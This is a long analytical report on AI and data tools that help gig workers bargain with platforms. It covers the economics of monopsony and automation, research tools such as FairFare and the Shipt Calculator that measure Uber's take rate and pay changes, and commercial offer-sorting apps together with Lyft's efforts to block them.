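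Part of the benefit from a higher e is new value. At $20 an hour, someone who values her time at $21 stays at home, although her work would produce $25. If the wage rises to $22.50, she takes the job, and society gains $4 an hour, the difference between what she produces and the value of her time. If the raise attracts ten extra hours like this, from people who value their time at $21.25 on average, the new value is $37.50. The employer also pays $2.50 more for each of the 100 hours that people were already working, which transfers $250 to workers without creating value. A $100 tool that produced this raise would therefore be worth buying for the workers, but it would be a net loss for society because it cost more than the new value it created. If the extra hours came from a rival firm where the work was worth just as much, there would be no new value.

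Being able to switch seems to matter a great deal to Uber drivers. In *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026) combined randomised pay experiments with a natural experiment in which some drivers had access to a competing platform. Access to one competitor nearly doubled e, from roughly 0.5 to roughly 1. It also cut the implied markdown, the share of a worker's output that the formula predicts the employer will keep, from 68% to about 50%. A comparison tool would probably have a smaller effect, because gaining a second app is a bigger change than getting better information about the apps a driver already has.

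Those markdowns look too large to take literally. Uber's average take rate in Britain is about a quarter, so either the company uses only some of the power that the experiments imply or the formula doesn't suit platforms. Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, thinks the usual approach doesn't suit them, because platforms set prices for customers as well as workers, and many workers use several apps at once. Fisher's model, estimated with public data on Uber, allows for both. In it, Uber's power over drivers lowers their earnings by 15% without making rides cheaper for passengers. Even if the loss is only 15%, drivers would have a good deal of pay to recover with a tool.

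Other tools start a contest in which each side spends money to cancel out the other's efforts. Suppose drivers spend $2 million on a program that predicts when the platform is about to raise its offers, so they can hold out for better ones. The platform then spends $3 million making its offers harder to predict. Drivers' pay returns to where it started and the two sides are together $5 million worse off, but neither can stop spending first without risking a loss to the other.

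If drivers use AI to appeal deactivations and the platform uses AI to reject those appeals, much of the effort is wasted. But when an appeal corrects a real mistake, a good driver returns to work and passengers get their rides, so the appeal creates value as well as transferring money.

### How far the case for pro-worker AI applies

Pro-worker AI should make workers more productive, so Acemoglu and colleagues have to explain why employers wouldn't buy it. They accept that it may not be feasible yet, or may be less profitable than the alternatives. Some companies may also see no point in it because they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would surpass people at most work, within a few years. But the economists doubt that these reasons fully explain the lack of pro-worker AI, and think that both buyers and developers of AI have the wrong incentives.

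On the buyers' side, managers in conflict with a union may automate to depend less on its members. Managers without a union may automate to capture workers' rents, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. For example, if a worker earns $27 an hour but could get $20 in another job, and a machine can do the same work for $24 an hour, the firm saves $3 an hour by buying the machine. But society loses $4 an hour, because it spends $24 to free up a worker whose time is worth $20.

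*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) finds evidence that between 1980 and 2016, American firms widely targeted automation at jobs that paid unusually well for the skills involved. Automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than the workers' opportunity cost. Wage losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles of each affected group, which is consistent with this targeting. Cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3%, but the loss of these jobs cancelled 60–90% of that gain.

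Acemoglu and colleagues argue that developers build too few of these tools because of customers who want automation, business models built around selling it, and an "ideological vision" of AGI as the field's highest goal. Workers may also resist tools that require them to learn new skills.

Some of this applies even more strongly to countervailing tools. An employer could profit from pro-worker AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues can imagine the market correcting itself in the long run. A tool that helps workers bargain for a bigger share of the profits needs a different buyer, and developers used to selling to businesses will be slow to find one. The pursuit of AGI seems less important here, because matching Uber's payment records to passengers' fares doesn't require a breakthrough.

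The argument about rents complicates the case for better worker tools, because a tool that wins drivers more than they could earn elsewhere creates rents and gives the platform another reason to automate. A tool that makes it easier for drivers to leave should have the opposite effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that monopsony also encourages too much automation, because a firm that raises pay to attract one more worker has to raise it for its existing workers too. A new hire then costs the firm more than the wage, which makes a machine look cheaper by comparison. This distortion shrinks when workers can move more easily between employers.

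### What start-ups build and what workers want

Acemoglu and colleagues rely on anecdotes for their view that too much AI investment goes into automation. Shao and colleagues come closer to testing it. Between January and May 2025 they asked their 1,500 workers, from 104 occupations, how much they would like AI to take over particular tasks. Fifty-two AI experts rated how well AI could already do each task. The researchers then used a language model to match companies backed by Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley start-up investor, to the same tasks.

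The researchers emphasise that 41.0% of the matches were with tasks that workers did not much want to automate. This probably doesn't reflect a bias against what workers want. Workers were positive about automating only 46.1% of the 844 tasks, so start-ups that chose tasks at random would have picked unwanted ones more than half the time, if the researchers used the same cutoff for both figures. They also found no significant difference in the average number of start-ups per task between the wanted and unwanted groups. On this evidence, start-ups pay little attention to what workers want.

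The matches were concentrated in software development and business analysis. *Future of Work with AI Agents* covers only work done on a computer, so it leaves out driving and warehouse work, and its expert ratings of what AI can do are well out of date. An older paper, *Follow the money* (2024), also matched Y Combinator start-ups to occupations. It found that routine office work and data analysis were highly exposed, and that the work of judges and surgeons was less exposed, mainly because of ethical concerns and high stakes.

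Newer evidence on start-ups is more encouraging for workers. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that industries more exposed to generative AI had 20% more start-up formation than less exposed ones. A growing share of these start-ups offered new AI products and services rather than only automating their own operations. Employment and wages rose overall in the more exposed industries. This does not refute Acemoglu and colleagues, since a new AI product can still replace its customers' staff, but it is hard to reconcile with a market in which firms seek only to cut jobs.

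*Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) looked at conversations with the company's Claude models. When businesses built Claude into their own software, 77% of the transcripts showed automation, mostly people handing over a whole task, and 12% showed people working with the model or learning from it. On Claude.ai, the chatbot anyone can use, the split was nearly even. This fits the idea that selling to businesses pulls AI towards automation. But connecting a model directly to other software suits automation anyway. A driver who asked a chatbot to write a whole appeal against deactivation would also count as automating a task.

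None of these sources counts tools that help workers against employers. They show whether AI replaces people or assists them, and a countervailing tool could do either. Shao and colleagues also did not ask workers whether they wanted help checking their pay or challenging a manager. The case that the market supplies too few countervailing tools therefore rests on the incentives in the worked example and the history of people who have tried to build such tools.

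### Is there an unpriced harm?

The economist Joshua Gans objects that Acemoglu and colleagues have not clearly identified what the market fails to price. Economists saw fossil fuels as a problem because buyers didn't pay for the pollution, and Gans wants to see an equivalent for AI. He also finds it hard to connect Acemoglu and colleagues' short discussion of market failure to the nine policy directions they recommend. Finally, he sees a paradox in their definition of pro-worker AI. Expertise pays well partly because it is scarce. A tool that gives more people the same abilities makes it less scarce, but so does universal education, which people don't consider anti-worker.

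*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the free-market think tank American Enterprise Institute, takes up his critique. It argues that the effects of technology on jobs depend on millions of business decisions and rarely follow a plan made in Washington.

Gans has a point about path dependence and the AGI ideology. They might explain what companies choose to build, but they don't show that anyone bears a cost the market ignores. The argument about rents comes much closer to showing such a cost. When the firm in the earlier example automates a $27 job, it counts all $27 as a saving, although $7 of that is just income the worker loses. The firm ignores that loss in the same way that a power station can ignore the harm from its smoke. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the damage from automation only up to 2016, so their figure may not hold for AI. Even so, Gans's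 objection is stronger against the Brookings essay than against the research behind it.

Gans's paradox about scarcity does not affect countervailing tools, because a driver doesn't need a rare skill to benefit from knowing Uber's cut. His requirement that something be unpriced does affect them. A developer can't charge drivers who benefit from a tool without subscribing, but if the platform loses exactly what those drivers gain, the unpriced effect is a transfer, not a loss to society. Tools that make it easier to leave a bad employer, or that correct real mistakes, meet Gans's requirement. A tool that only helps drivers win a larger share of the same fares does not, so the case for supporting it has to rest on fairness.

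### The cost of replacing a driver

No tool can raise pay for long above the cost of replacing the worker. If a driverless car can carry a passenger for $12 and a driver wants $14, the platform will eventually send the car. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the extreme case, in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages in that economy converge to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work.

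Robotaxis are bringing this limit closer for drivers. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Waymo had around 3,000 robotaxis in at least ten American cities, and that Uber's chief executive thinks most of its rides could be driverless within a couple of decades. So far, the effects differ from what the simple argument predicts. *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, by Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings, compares five robotaxi cities with the rest of the United States between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. The platforms' fee rate, which is roughly their take rate, fell by 17.6% in the robotaxi cities and rose by 6.9% elsewhere. In San Francisco it fell from 19.0% to 10.2%, while passengers' fares stayed the same and drivers earned 16% more per quarter.

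Waymo may have helped those drivers by competing with Uber and Lyft for passengers, which would give the platforms a reason to accept a smaller cut. Gridwise can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in those cities. A few thousand cars are also far too few to replace most drivers yet.

Drivers can keep more of each fare and still earn less if they get fewer fares, and a tool that measures the platform's take rate won't help with that. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites Gridwise data showing that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Quartz reports that drivers in the five robotaxi cities completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, compared with a fall of 2.6% nationwide. In Atlanta, where drivers complained to the council about their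 pay, the platforms' fee rate had dropped from 18.4% to 13.1%.

Platforms that run their own driverless cars alongside human drivers will have to decide whether the cars or the drivers get the best fares. Castro, Gao and Martin found in a working paper, described by UCLA Anderson Review, that drivers' income can fall if a platform manages this transition badly. Drivers would have good reason to want a tool that checked how the platform shared out the work. But the platform's cut may be too small for such a tool to raise their pay much. In San Francisco the typical fee is now $1.64 on a fare of $16.95. If drivers used a tool to win all of that fee, any further raise would have to come from passengers, who could switch to Waymo.

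## How do non-commercial data tools for gig workers work, and what have they achieved?

Universities, unions and non-profits have built some of the tools that businesses have little reason to supply. These groups don't need subscribers to cover their costs, but they still have to get the data, persuade workers to share it and find somebody who can act on the results. The tools described here have each enrolled from about a dozen to about 800 workers. One showed that some workers' pay had fallen while the average rose, and another saved union lawyers hours of typing. A third may have helped a union win a new law. None of the published evaluations shows that a tool raised workers' pay.

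### From rating clients to pooling pay records

One of the earliest of these tools was Turkopticon, for people who do short online tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk let businesses judge workers but not the other way round. Turkopticon gave workers a place to rate the businesses and read each other's ratings. *FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a later tool, describes this as subverting a one-sided system.

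A worker can't tell from her own pay how a new pay formula has affected other workers' pay. Workers at Shipt, a grocery-delivery company owned by the retailer Target, had this problem in 2020. Shipt had paid them $5 an order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods, so delivering $50 of groceries earned $8.75 before tips. That spring it began testing an unpublished formula, which it said would better reflect the effort each order took. Some workers said they were earning less.

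Organisers working with the non-profit Coworker.org asked Shipt workers for screenshots of their pay history and typed the figures into a spreadsheet. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, describe the Shipt Calculator, which they built with the organisers to automate this. Workers texted their screenshots to a phone number, and software read the date, order value, pay and tip. Anyone who had sent at least ten orders could text back "PAY" to learn how many of those orders Shipt had paid under its new pay formula and what the old formula would have paid. The organisers preferred text messages to a website because many workers had no computer.

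Because the old formula was public, the researchers could calculate what each order would have paid under it. If Shipt had paid a different amount, they counted the order as one under the new formula. They compared actual and calculated pay for the same order, so a change in the kind of orders workers received could not distort the result.

The final data covered 5,271 orders from 140 workers. The average worker earned 57 cents more per order under the new formula, so Shipt could have truthfully announced that average pay had gone up. But 41% of workers got less than before, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same people tended to lose week after week. The researchers could not find out why, because they knew little about the workers apart from their pay and location.

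The 41% may not hold for Shipt's whole workforce of about 200,000, because the organisers who recruited the sample were campaigning over pay cuts. The software also misread some screenshots, such as reading $16 as $6. The researchers removed orders whose figures didn't add up, but any misreading they missed could have looked like an order paid under the new formula.

Shipt workers went on strike in October 2020 to demand pay transparency. Calacci and Pentland do not report that the company changed its pay formula in response. They had hoped that worker groups would reuse the calculator in their own campaigns, but by 2022 none had done so without researchers, because someone with programming skills had to run it and analyse the data. It is also unclear whether many workers wanted a tool they could keep using, since nearly half of those who used it sent all their screenshots in a single day.

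### How FairFare measures Uber's cut

FairFare is a web app that estimates Uber's take rate. According to Princeton Computer Science's *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*, it began after a ride-hailing transparency bill from the union Colorado Independent Drivers United failed in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the platforms' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could quote internal company data. That June, researchers with a grant to help communities audit platforms offered to collect data for the union's next attempt.

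Many union members suspected that Uber and Lyft stopped drivers from qualifying for advertised bonuses. To test this, drivers would have had to screenshot offers that disappear within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. In July an organiser suggested studying the take rate, the share of each fare that the platform keeps, because passengers kept telling drivers that they had paid far more than the driver received.

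The researchers first planned to put a flyer with a QR code in each car. Passengers would scan it and enter their fare, drivers would enter their pay, and software would match the two by car and time. The researchers dropped the plan after drivers pointed out that they could be deactivated if a passenger complained about being drawn into a discussion of pay, or if Uber treated the flyer as forbidden advertising.

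They turned instead to Argyle, a company that retrieves people's work and pay records with their permission. A driver signs in to Uber through FairFare, and Argyle copies the account's trip history, including the passengers' prices, then checks for new trips every day. To test the records, one researcher who drove for Uber gave colleagues several rides, and the figures matched what both sides saw in the app. FairFare covers only Uber because Lyft's records on Argyle did not include passengers' prices. For each trip, it calculates:

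take rate = platform fees ÷ (rider price − tips)

The driver then sees Uber's average, highest and lowest take rates on her own trips, and the union gets charts of everyone's data combined.

The union recruited 45 drivers, whose records covered 76,625 rides between 2017 and 2024. Passengers paid an average of $24.71, including a $2.82 tip, and Uber's fees averaged $7.44. Calacci and colleagues report an average take rate of 30%. The formula, which excludes tips, gives 34% when applied to those three averages. The gap may come from averaging each trip's percentage, but $7.44 is also 30% of $24.71, so the researchers may not have subtracted tips.

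The researchers also removed every trip on which Uber made a loss, for example because of a passenger discount, and left out driver bonuses. Both choices make Uber's share look larger. Binns and colleagues kept loss-making trips, so the figures of 30% for Colorado and 25% for Britain are not directly comparable.

The take rate in FairFare's Colorado data also changed widely over time, peaking at about 44% around 2021–22 and falling to about 24% in 2024 before starting to rise again. NELP's *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates July 2025 Update* (2025) cites a Columbia Business School study in which Uber's take rate instead rose from about 32%, when it introduced upfront pricing (its American form of dynamic pricing), to 42% by the end of 2024. Both could be right, since FairFare's Colorado figures come from only 45 drivers and a few people starting or stopping work could move the average.

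The choice of statistic matters as well. The most common take rate was 39% when high demand pushed up the fare and 27% at other times, but the average was 31% on those high-demand trips and 30% on all trips. More Perfect Union, a media outlet that campaigns for American workers, publicised preliminary FairFare figures in which the most common take rates were much higher, at about 53% and 46%. A campaign that relied on those early figures would have been open to attack once the later ones came out.

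Before FairFare showed drivers their own figure for Uber's cut, they guessed an average of 55%. The true figure for those who answered was 33%, still more than the 21% they thought would be fair. The result supported their complaint that Uber took too much, but it also showed that many had overestimated how much.

### Did FairFare help to pass Colorado's law?

In June 2024, Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 24-75, which makes platforms show drivers what passengers paid. Union organisers told Calacci and colleagues that FairFare had given them a clearer idea of what to ask for and better prepared them to negotiate with the companies. One said the research "helped us demand the need for transparency in our bill". The organisers found extreme cases, such as trips on which Uber took 80% or more, especially useful for backing up drivers' stories.

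This is weak evidence that the tool affected the law, because it comes from one 45-minute interview with two union officers. The interviewers were on the team that built FairFare and planned to keep working with the union, and one of the researchers was a part-time organiser there. Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers were "largely uncritical", perhaps because they did not want to offend a partner. They also say they cannot trace any wording in the law to their data. It would be better to ask legislators and company lobbyists what changed their minds, or to look for the figures in the record of the negotiations.

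The law set no maximum take rate and no minimum pay. The researchers' claim about FairFare's role has also become more modest. The summary of their paper's 2025 version said that organisers credited FairFare with helping to influence the bill's language and passage. The summary of the journal version, *FairFare* (2026), mentions only "state-level advocacy".

After a media campaign, drivers across the country signed up for FairFare. Princeton CITP's *Revolutionizing Rideshare* reports a total of more than 800 drivers and 800,000 rides. The researchers hoped to use this larger dataset to compare take rates before and after states or cities introduced minimum pay. That comparison could be more valuable than the original Colorado campaign, because a legislature can require platforms to disclose prices without finding out whether drivers end up better off.

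### Claiming wages after a wrongful deactivation

Several of the same researchers adapted FairFare to calculate the wages drivers lose when a platform deactivates them. *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes their work with Drivers Union, which represents deactivated drivers in Washington State. Drivers there have a legal right to appeal, and a panel that includes a neutral third party can order a platform to pay lost wages. The union bases each claim on the driver's average daily earnings in the 12 weeks before deactivation. A driver who earned $8,400 in those 84 days averaged $100 a day, so 30 days off the app would be worth $3,000, plus interest at 12%.

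The arithmetic is simple, but collecting the figures used to be slow. Union staff spent 20 to 25 minutes photographing the earnings screens on a driver's phone. The legal team then spent two to three hours copying the numbers into a spreadsheet and calculating the interest. If a week was missing, the driver had to come back for another appointment.

With FareShare, a staff member signs the driver up in two or three minutes, and Argyle supplies the trip records within a day. A lawyer enters the date of the deactivation and gets a report about two minutes later. Rao and colleagues calculate that this could cut the time spent on documents by more than 95%. The actual saving was smaller because the lawyers did not yet trust the tool enough to give up screenshots. One staff member said, "We still collect data the same way," but added that the tool helped the legal team a lot.

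During a three-month trial that began at the end of 2024, 122 users connected 178 Uber and Lyft accounts. Records from 35 of the accounts (20%) did not arrive, mostly because of errors at Argyle that neither the union nor the researchers could fix. Uber also warned some drivers by email that someone had signed in from another city, which frightened people who were already fighting to get back onto the app. After repeated failures, the lawyers gave up on FareShare for some cases.

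When FareShare worked, the lawyers found uses for it that the researchers had not planned. In one case, its location data confirmed a trip in Vancouver, Washington, that the company had left out. The lawyers also used a driver's Uber records to open negotiations with Lyft.

Rao and colleagues do not report whether FareShare won drivers more money or got them back to work sooner. The union had already helped more than 1,400 drivers regain access to the platforms and recover about $3.5 million under the new laws, and an earlier study found that 80% of drivers who qualified for the union's help had their deactivations overturned. Those results show the value of legal rights and trained representatives, a system that was already working and that FareShare makes cheaper to run.

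### Depending on a payroll-data service

Using Argyle meant that FairFare and FareShare did not need the screenshots that had slowed down the Shipt organisers, but it also made both tools depend on the same company. Drivers had to trust Argyle with access to their accounts, in addition to trusting the researchers and the union. Argyle states in its terms that it will pass data only to partners the worker has approved, and that it has no relationship with companies such as Uber. Calacci and colleagues still warn that Argyle might resell access to the data, or that a court might order someone to reveal which drivers had taken part.

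Uber could also stop showing passengers' prices in the records that Argyle copies. Calacci and colleagues think that scrutinizing Uber but not its rival Lyft could provoke Uber into restricting access. They planned to develop their own way of collecting data.

Drivers have other ways to get records. The Oxford study of British Uber drivers used records obtained through legal access requests, but these took a lot of work to decode. Drivers Union has used tax data, which shows Uber's cut because the company's tax forms include it in the driver's income and leave the driver to deduct it as an expense. The union's *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025) reports that the average amount Uber kept per trip rose from $4.69 in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024. This method needs no access to anyone's Uber account, but annual totals can't show which trips were a bad deal, and some of the rise could reflect inflation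 or longer trips.

### Asking workers to enter their own data

Unlike FairFare, Gig2Gether asks workers to enter their own earnings and expenses instead of using payroll services, and it brings together people from different kinds of gig work. For *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consulted 11 policy experts and 14 gig workers before building the tool. Both groups wanted better evidence on pay, unpaid time, discrimination and safety. But the experts wanted to measure the stress of gig work, while the workers were more interested in learning how others coped with it.

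The finished web app therefore lets workers post stories about their jobs as well as track their money. *Gig2Gether* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-day trial that recruited 16 people who drove for Uber, looked after pets through Rover or freelanced on Upwork. Two dropped out, one because he feared that taking part would break Uber's rules. The other 14 shared 27 stories and uploaded 120 income records. Two-thirds of the stories offered advice, such as how to stay safe with a difficult customer, and the rest described problems. Drivers liked almost as many stories by pet-sitters as by other drivers, and most workers who posted stories were willing to let policymakers read them.

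The researchers paid participants $15 for each day they added something, so the trial can't show whether people would keep contributing without pay. One person also supplied 41 of the 120 income records. More importantly, the page meant to compare workers' earnings contained no real data. Participants could say they wanted to know, for example, whether a better car brings in bigger tips, but they could not yet find out from Gig2Gether. The trial tested a bookkeeping app with a discussion page, and did not establish whether pooled data could help these workers bargain.

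### A test outside gig work

Home-care workers, who look after older and disabled people, also rarely meet their colleagues. For *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work*, Ming, Tolera and colleagues (2025) adapted WeClock, an open-source phone app, for workers in New York State. Their main partner was Healthcare Workers Rising, a non-profit linked to the health-care union 1199SEIU. The app tracked workers' locations so the researchers could compare time at clients' homes with paid hours. Workers also kept a short daily journal about unpaid tasks, expenses and how they felt.

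Thirteen workers completed a trial lasting four to eight weeks. The researchers found about half an hour of discrepancies between one woman's tracked, recorded and paid hours. Another noticed while uploading her payslips that her employer had not paid her holiday overtime. In 36 of the 138 journal entries, workers reported paying for a bus or taxi, and in 19, arriving early or leaving late. But in 113 entries, they said they were satisfied with their work. Some did not report extra tasks because they considered them a normal part of caring for someone.

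Automatic tracking needed a lot of human help. Poor internet connections made one worker's shifts look later and shorter than they were, and three people broke or changed their phones. Few workers uploaded timesheets unless a researcher guided them through it. The workers worried less about their own privacy than the organisers had expected, but more about their clients'. One turned off location tracking because it could reveal a client's address.

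The organisers found the data useful for deciding where and when to meet workers, but it mostly confirmed what they already knew. One called it "exactly what I expected". They thought they would need records from hundreds of workers to persuade policymakers. Another feared that workers who had reported a problem might feel they had done their part and be less inclined to act together. Individual workers doubted that evidence alone would help them. "I can't defend myself," one said, adding that she would need somebody to support her.

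Pooling data was likely to reveal less here than at Uber or Shipt, because the 11 workers Ming and colleagues interviewed worked for eight agencies and did not share a single hidden pay formula. The app could find mistakes in a worker's pay, but the worker then needed a union or a regulator to take up the case. Washington's drivers already had a union lawyer and a panel that could award back pay.

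### Reach, results and control

| Tool | Built by | Workers in the study | Main practical result | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipt Calculator | MIT researchers, with organisers | 140 | Revealed uneven pay cuts | No worker group using it independently by 2022 |
| FairFare | University researchers, with a Colorado union | 45, later over 800 nationally | Gave the union its own figures for talks on a law | Listed as closed in 2026 |
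| FareShare | Many of the FairFare team, with Drivers Union | 122 users | Faster wage claims | In use in 2025; unclear in 2026 |
| Gig2Gether | Researchers at several US universities | 14 | Workers exchanged advice and tracked income | Seven-day trial; unclear in 2026 |
| Adapted WeClock | Cornell researchers, with a non-profit | 13 | Found small gaps in pay | Trial over; unclear in 2026 |

Civic Tech Field Guide's *FairFare* (2025), an entry in a directory of public-interest technology, is the evidence that FairFare has closed. Last changed in July 2026, it describes the project as "put to rest" but doesn't explain why. FareShare enrolled drivers through FairFare's sign-up page, so it will have needed a replacement if that page has gone. *FareShare* (2026), the version published in April, still reports the original three-month trial with 178 accounts.

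University researchers played a central part in all five tools, which makes it harder to say how accountable the tools are to workers. The Colorado union chose FairFare's question and its members vetoed the plan to involve passengers, so they had real influence over the design. But only the research team could see the full data. Calacci and Pentland also concede that workers did not own the data in the Shipt Calculator. *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "data collectives" to mean organisations and tools through which workers pool their data, and treats who should govern and maintain them as an open question.

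In Washington, university ethics rules required each driver to press a button before the union could see her records. The union's organisers wanted to share records by default and have their own staff explain the terms, because drivers already trusted them. When drivers forgot to press the button, the lawyers could not see the records and had to ask the researchers to send them manually. In at least one case, this happened after negotiations with Lyft had begun.

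## Which worker tools does the market sell, and how do platforms respond?

Drivers can also buy apps that sort the offers from Uber and Lyft. Mystro, Maxymo and GigU cost about $5 to $19 a month, according to The Hustle's *The third-party apps Uber and Lyft are trying to kill*. These apps sell because the benefit goes to the driver who pays, but they may do little for drivers as a group, since a bad trip that one driver turns down can go to another. Lyft has blocked one of the apps and threatened to deactivate drivers who use them, and Uber sued GigU in Brazil and lost. All three apps were still on sale in mid-2025.

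### Sorting offers in 15 seconds

An American driver typically has about 15 seconds to accept or refuse a trip, and must weigh the pay against the distance, the time and the passenger's rating. The apps calculate what each offer is worth. Suppose an offer pays $12 for an eight-mile trip, the passenger is two miles away, and the whole job will take half an hour. That is $1.20 a mile over the ten miles, and $24 an hour. If the car costs 30 cents a mile to run, the driver keeps $9, or $18 an hour. The driver sets a minimum in advance, and the app compares each offer with it.

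GigU, which began in Rio de Janeiro as StopClub and reached the United States in May 2025, colour-codes each offer a driver receives. According to GigU's *Driving the Gig Economy's Dignity Revolution*, green offers meet the driver's earnings goal, yellow ones are worth considering and red ones fall short. The app can also read offers aloud and show the pick-up and drop-off points on a map. It keeps screenshots of each offer, which could help a driver who is later paid less than the platform promised.

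Mystro runs Uber and Lyft side by side, automatically accepts a trip that meets the driver's conditions, and then closes the other app so that a second offer doesn't arrive. It can also reject passengers below a certain rating. Gibbins, who wrote about Mystro in 2019 for a drivers' blog whose founder advises the company, was surprised by how many drivers used it purely for safety, because without it they had to tap the phone while driving. Maxymo also filters offers and can accept or refuse them automatically.

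The apps can see an offer through a phone's accessibility features, which are designed for uses such as reading the screen aloud to blind people. The Hustle adds that they use the platforms' APIs, official channels for exchanging data between programs. That seems doubtful, at least for GigU, which says it doesn't use them. Lyft has no public API for drivers' tools anyway, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Lyft Threatens Driver Deactivation Over Third-Party Earnings Apps*.

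It is hard to tell how many drivers use these apps. GigU's *They Don't Want You to Choose Better. We Do* mentions "millions of ride offers" that its users scan every day in Brazil and the United States, but the number of users is much smaller because each driver scans many offers. If each driver scanned 100 offers a day, 20,000 drivers would produce two million.

Gridwise, the company behind the comparison of robotaxi cities, has an app that records what drivers earn and how far they drive, and it also sells analysis of their pooled data to other businesses. Those customers may not be on the drivers' side. A platform, for example, could use the data to find out how little its rivals pay in a particular city. But selling data can also fund measurement that few drivers would pay for, and any driver can read the robotaxi comparison.

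### Do the apps raise pay?

Mystro and GigU both claim that drivers can earn up to 30% more, which could describe only the luckiest user. GigU also applies the figure to earnings in one place and profits in another. If a driver takes in $200 a day and spends $80 on the car, a 30% increase in the $120 profit is $36, or only 18% of earnings. The Rideshare Guy gives a lower figure, 10–15% more income, and attributes it to unnamed research. None of these figures comes with a sample or a method, so they are unverified.

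The apps could be worth buying even if the claims are greatly exaggerated. For a driver who takes home $2,000 a month, a 1% gain covers even a $19 monthly subscription. The prices are also high enough to support a business. A tool that cost $2 million a year to run would need about 33,000 subscribers at $5 a month, or fewer than 9,000 at $19.

It is harder to say whether drivers gain as a group. Suppose two drivers share six half-hour trips, three paying $15 and three paying $9. If the trips are assigned at random, each driver can expect to earn $36. If one buys an app and takes only the $15 trips, that driver earns $45 and the other earns $27, so their combined pay from the trips is unchanged.

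| Invented example | Driver A | Driver B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the app | $36.00 | $36.00 | $72.00 |
| Only A has the app | $45.00 | $27.00 | $72.00 |
| Both have it, and the platform raises the $9 trips to $12 | $40.50 | $40.50 | $81.00 |

In the second row, A earns 25% more than before, entirely at B's expense. Someone comparing the two drivers would find that A, who has the app, earns 67% more than B, and might greatly overestimate the app's benefit. Comparisons between users and non-users can therefore mislead even if the two groups are equally skilled and work the same hours.

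GigU says the extra money comes out of "the platforms' healthy cuts". It could in the third row, where nobody will accept $9 and the platform has to offer more. But the platform might raise the passenger's fare instead, or wait for a driver desperate enough to take the trip. Binns and colleagues' figures show that Uber's British drivers are idle for nearly half their logged-in time, so one of them will probably accept.

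Refusing trips can also hurt drivers by revealing the least they will accept. If a driver's app rejects everything below $1.20 a mile, a platform that sets offers partly on drivers' behaviour, as Uber's chief executive has described, could then offer $1.21. The British drivers who gained from dynamic pricing also tended to accept slightly more offers, perhaps because their offers were better, so a large gain from refusing trips looks less certain.

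Some of the sorting is useful to everyone, though. A trip that takes one driver an hour from home may take another most of the way home. If the first refuses it and the second accepts, both save fuel and unpaid driving without taking anything from each other. Mystro can also cut waiting by keeping a driver available on two platforms, although a driver could do that by hand with more effort.

A good experiment would give the app to a tenth of the drivers in some cities and to most of the drivers in others, then compare the pay of drivers without the app across the two groups of cities. If those drivers earned less where most of their colleagues had the app, the users' gains would be coming at least partly from them. If they earned more, the app would be forcing the platform to offer higher pay.

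### A courier checks Uber's mileage

An Uber Eats courier created UberCheats to help recover money from the platform after a trip. At the time, Uber generally hid exact delivery addresses once a trip ended, so couriers could not easily check how far they had travelled. UberCheats extracted the coordinates from their receipts, calculated the distance and compared it with Uber's recorded distance. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA data from algorithm tool created by Uber Eats worker* reports that couriers logged about 6,000 trips and that Uber appeared to have underpaid 17% of them, or roughly 1,000.

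Couriers who already suspected a problem were probably the most likely to install the tool, so the rate across all deliveries could be much lower. Uber responded that its app uses real-time information to set prices that attract couriers, keep waits short and maximise earnings, but that doesn't explain why a recorded distance would be too short.

UberCheats had a better claim to help couriers as a group than an app that picks out the best offers, because no other courier loses anything when Uber corrects an underpaid trip. But Google removed the browser extension from the Chrome store in early 2021, at least for a time, reportedly after Uber complained about the use of its trademark. A developer who works around a platform may therefore still need the approval of the company that runs the store.

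### Lyft's blocks and warnings

Mystro ran into both problems in 2019. It stopped working with Lyft that March. Its developer released a fix a week later, but that soon stopped working too, and Lyft blocked each new version. By June, drivers who wanted to keep using it had to download it from Mystro's website to a computer and transfer it to their phones. They had to repeat part of this process whenever the phone restarted.

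Lyft told Gibbins that developers who tried to access its platform without "a formal relationship" harmed riders and drivers, and that developers could apply for one. It had said little to drivers beforehand. Adam, who used Mystro every day, first assumed Mystro was at fault and kept paying while the app did not work. He decided the new installation routine was worth the trouble, but several other drivers gave up.

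Gibbins thought Lyft wanted to stop drivers from switching to Uber. She predicted that the plan would backfire because most drivers got more work from Uber and would keep that app if they had to choose. The number of drivers using Lyft's Android app each day fell by 18% in the second quarter of 2019, according to figures she cites from the data company SimilarWeb. But the drop could have had many causes, and she doesn't show that Mystro had enough users to account for much of it.

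In mid-2025 Lyft warned drivers it had detected using unauthorised apps that it could deactivate their accounts, and told them to remove any devices they did not recognise from those accounts. Its stated reasons were that the apps did not meet its security standards and that drivers were sharing their login details. According to The Hustle, a spokesperson also said the apps delayed responses, enabled automatic cancellations and put drivers who followed the rules at a disadvantage.

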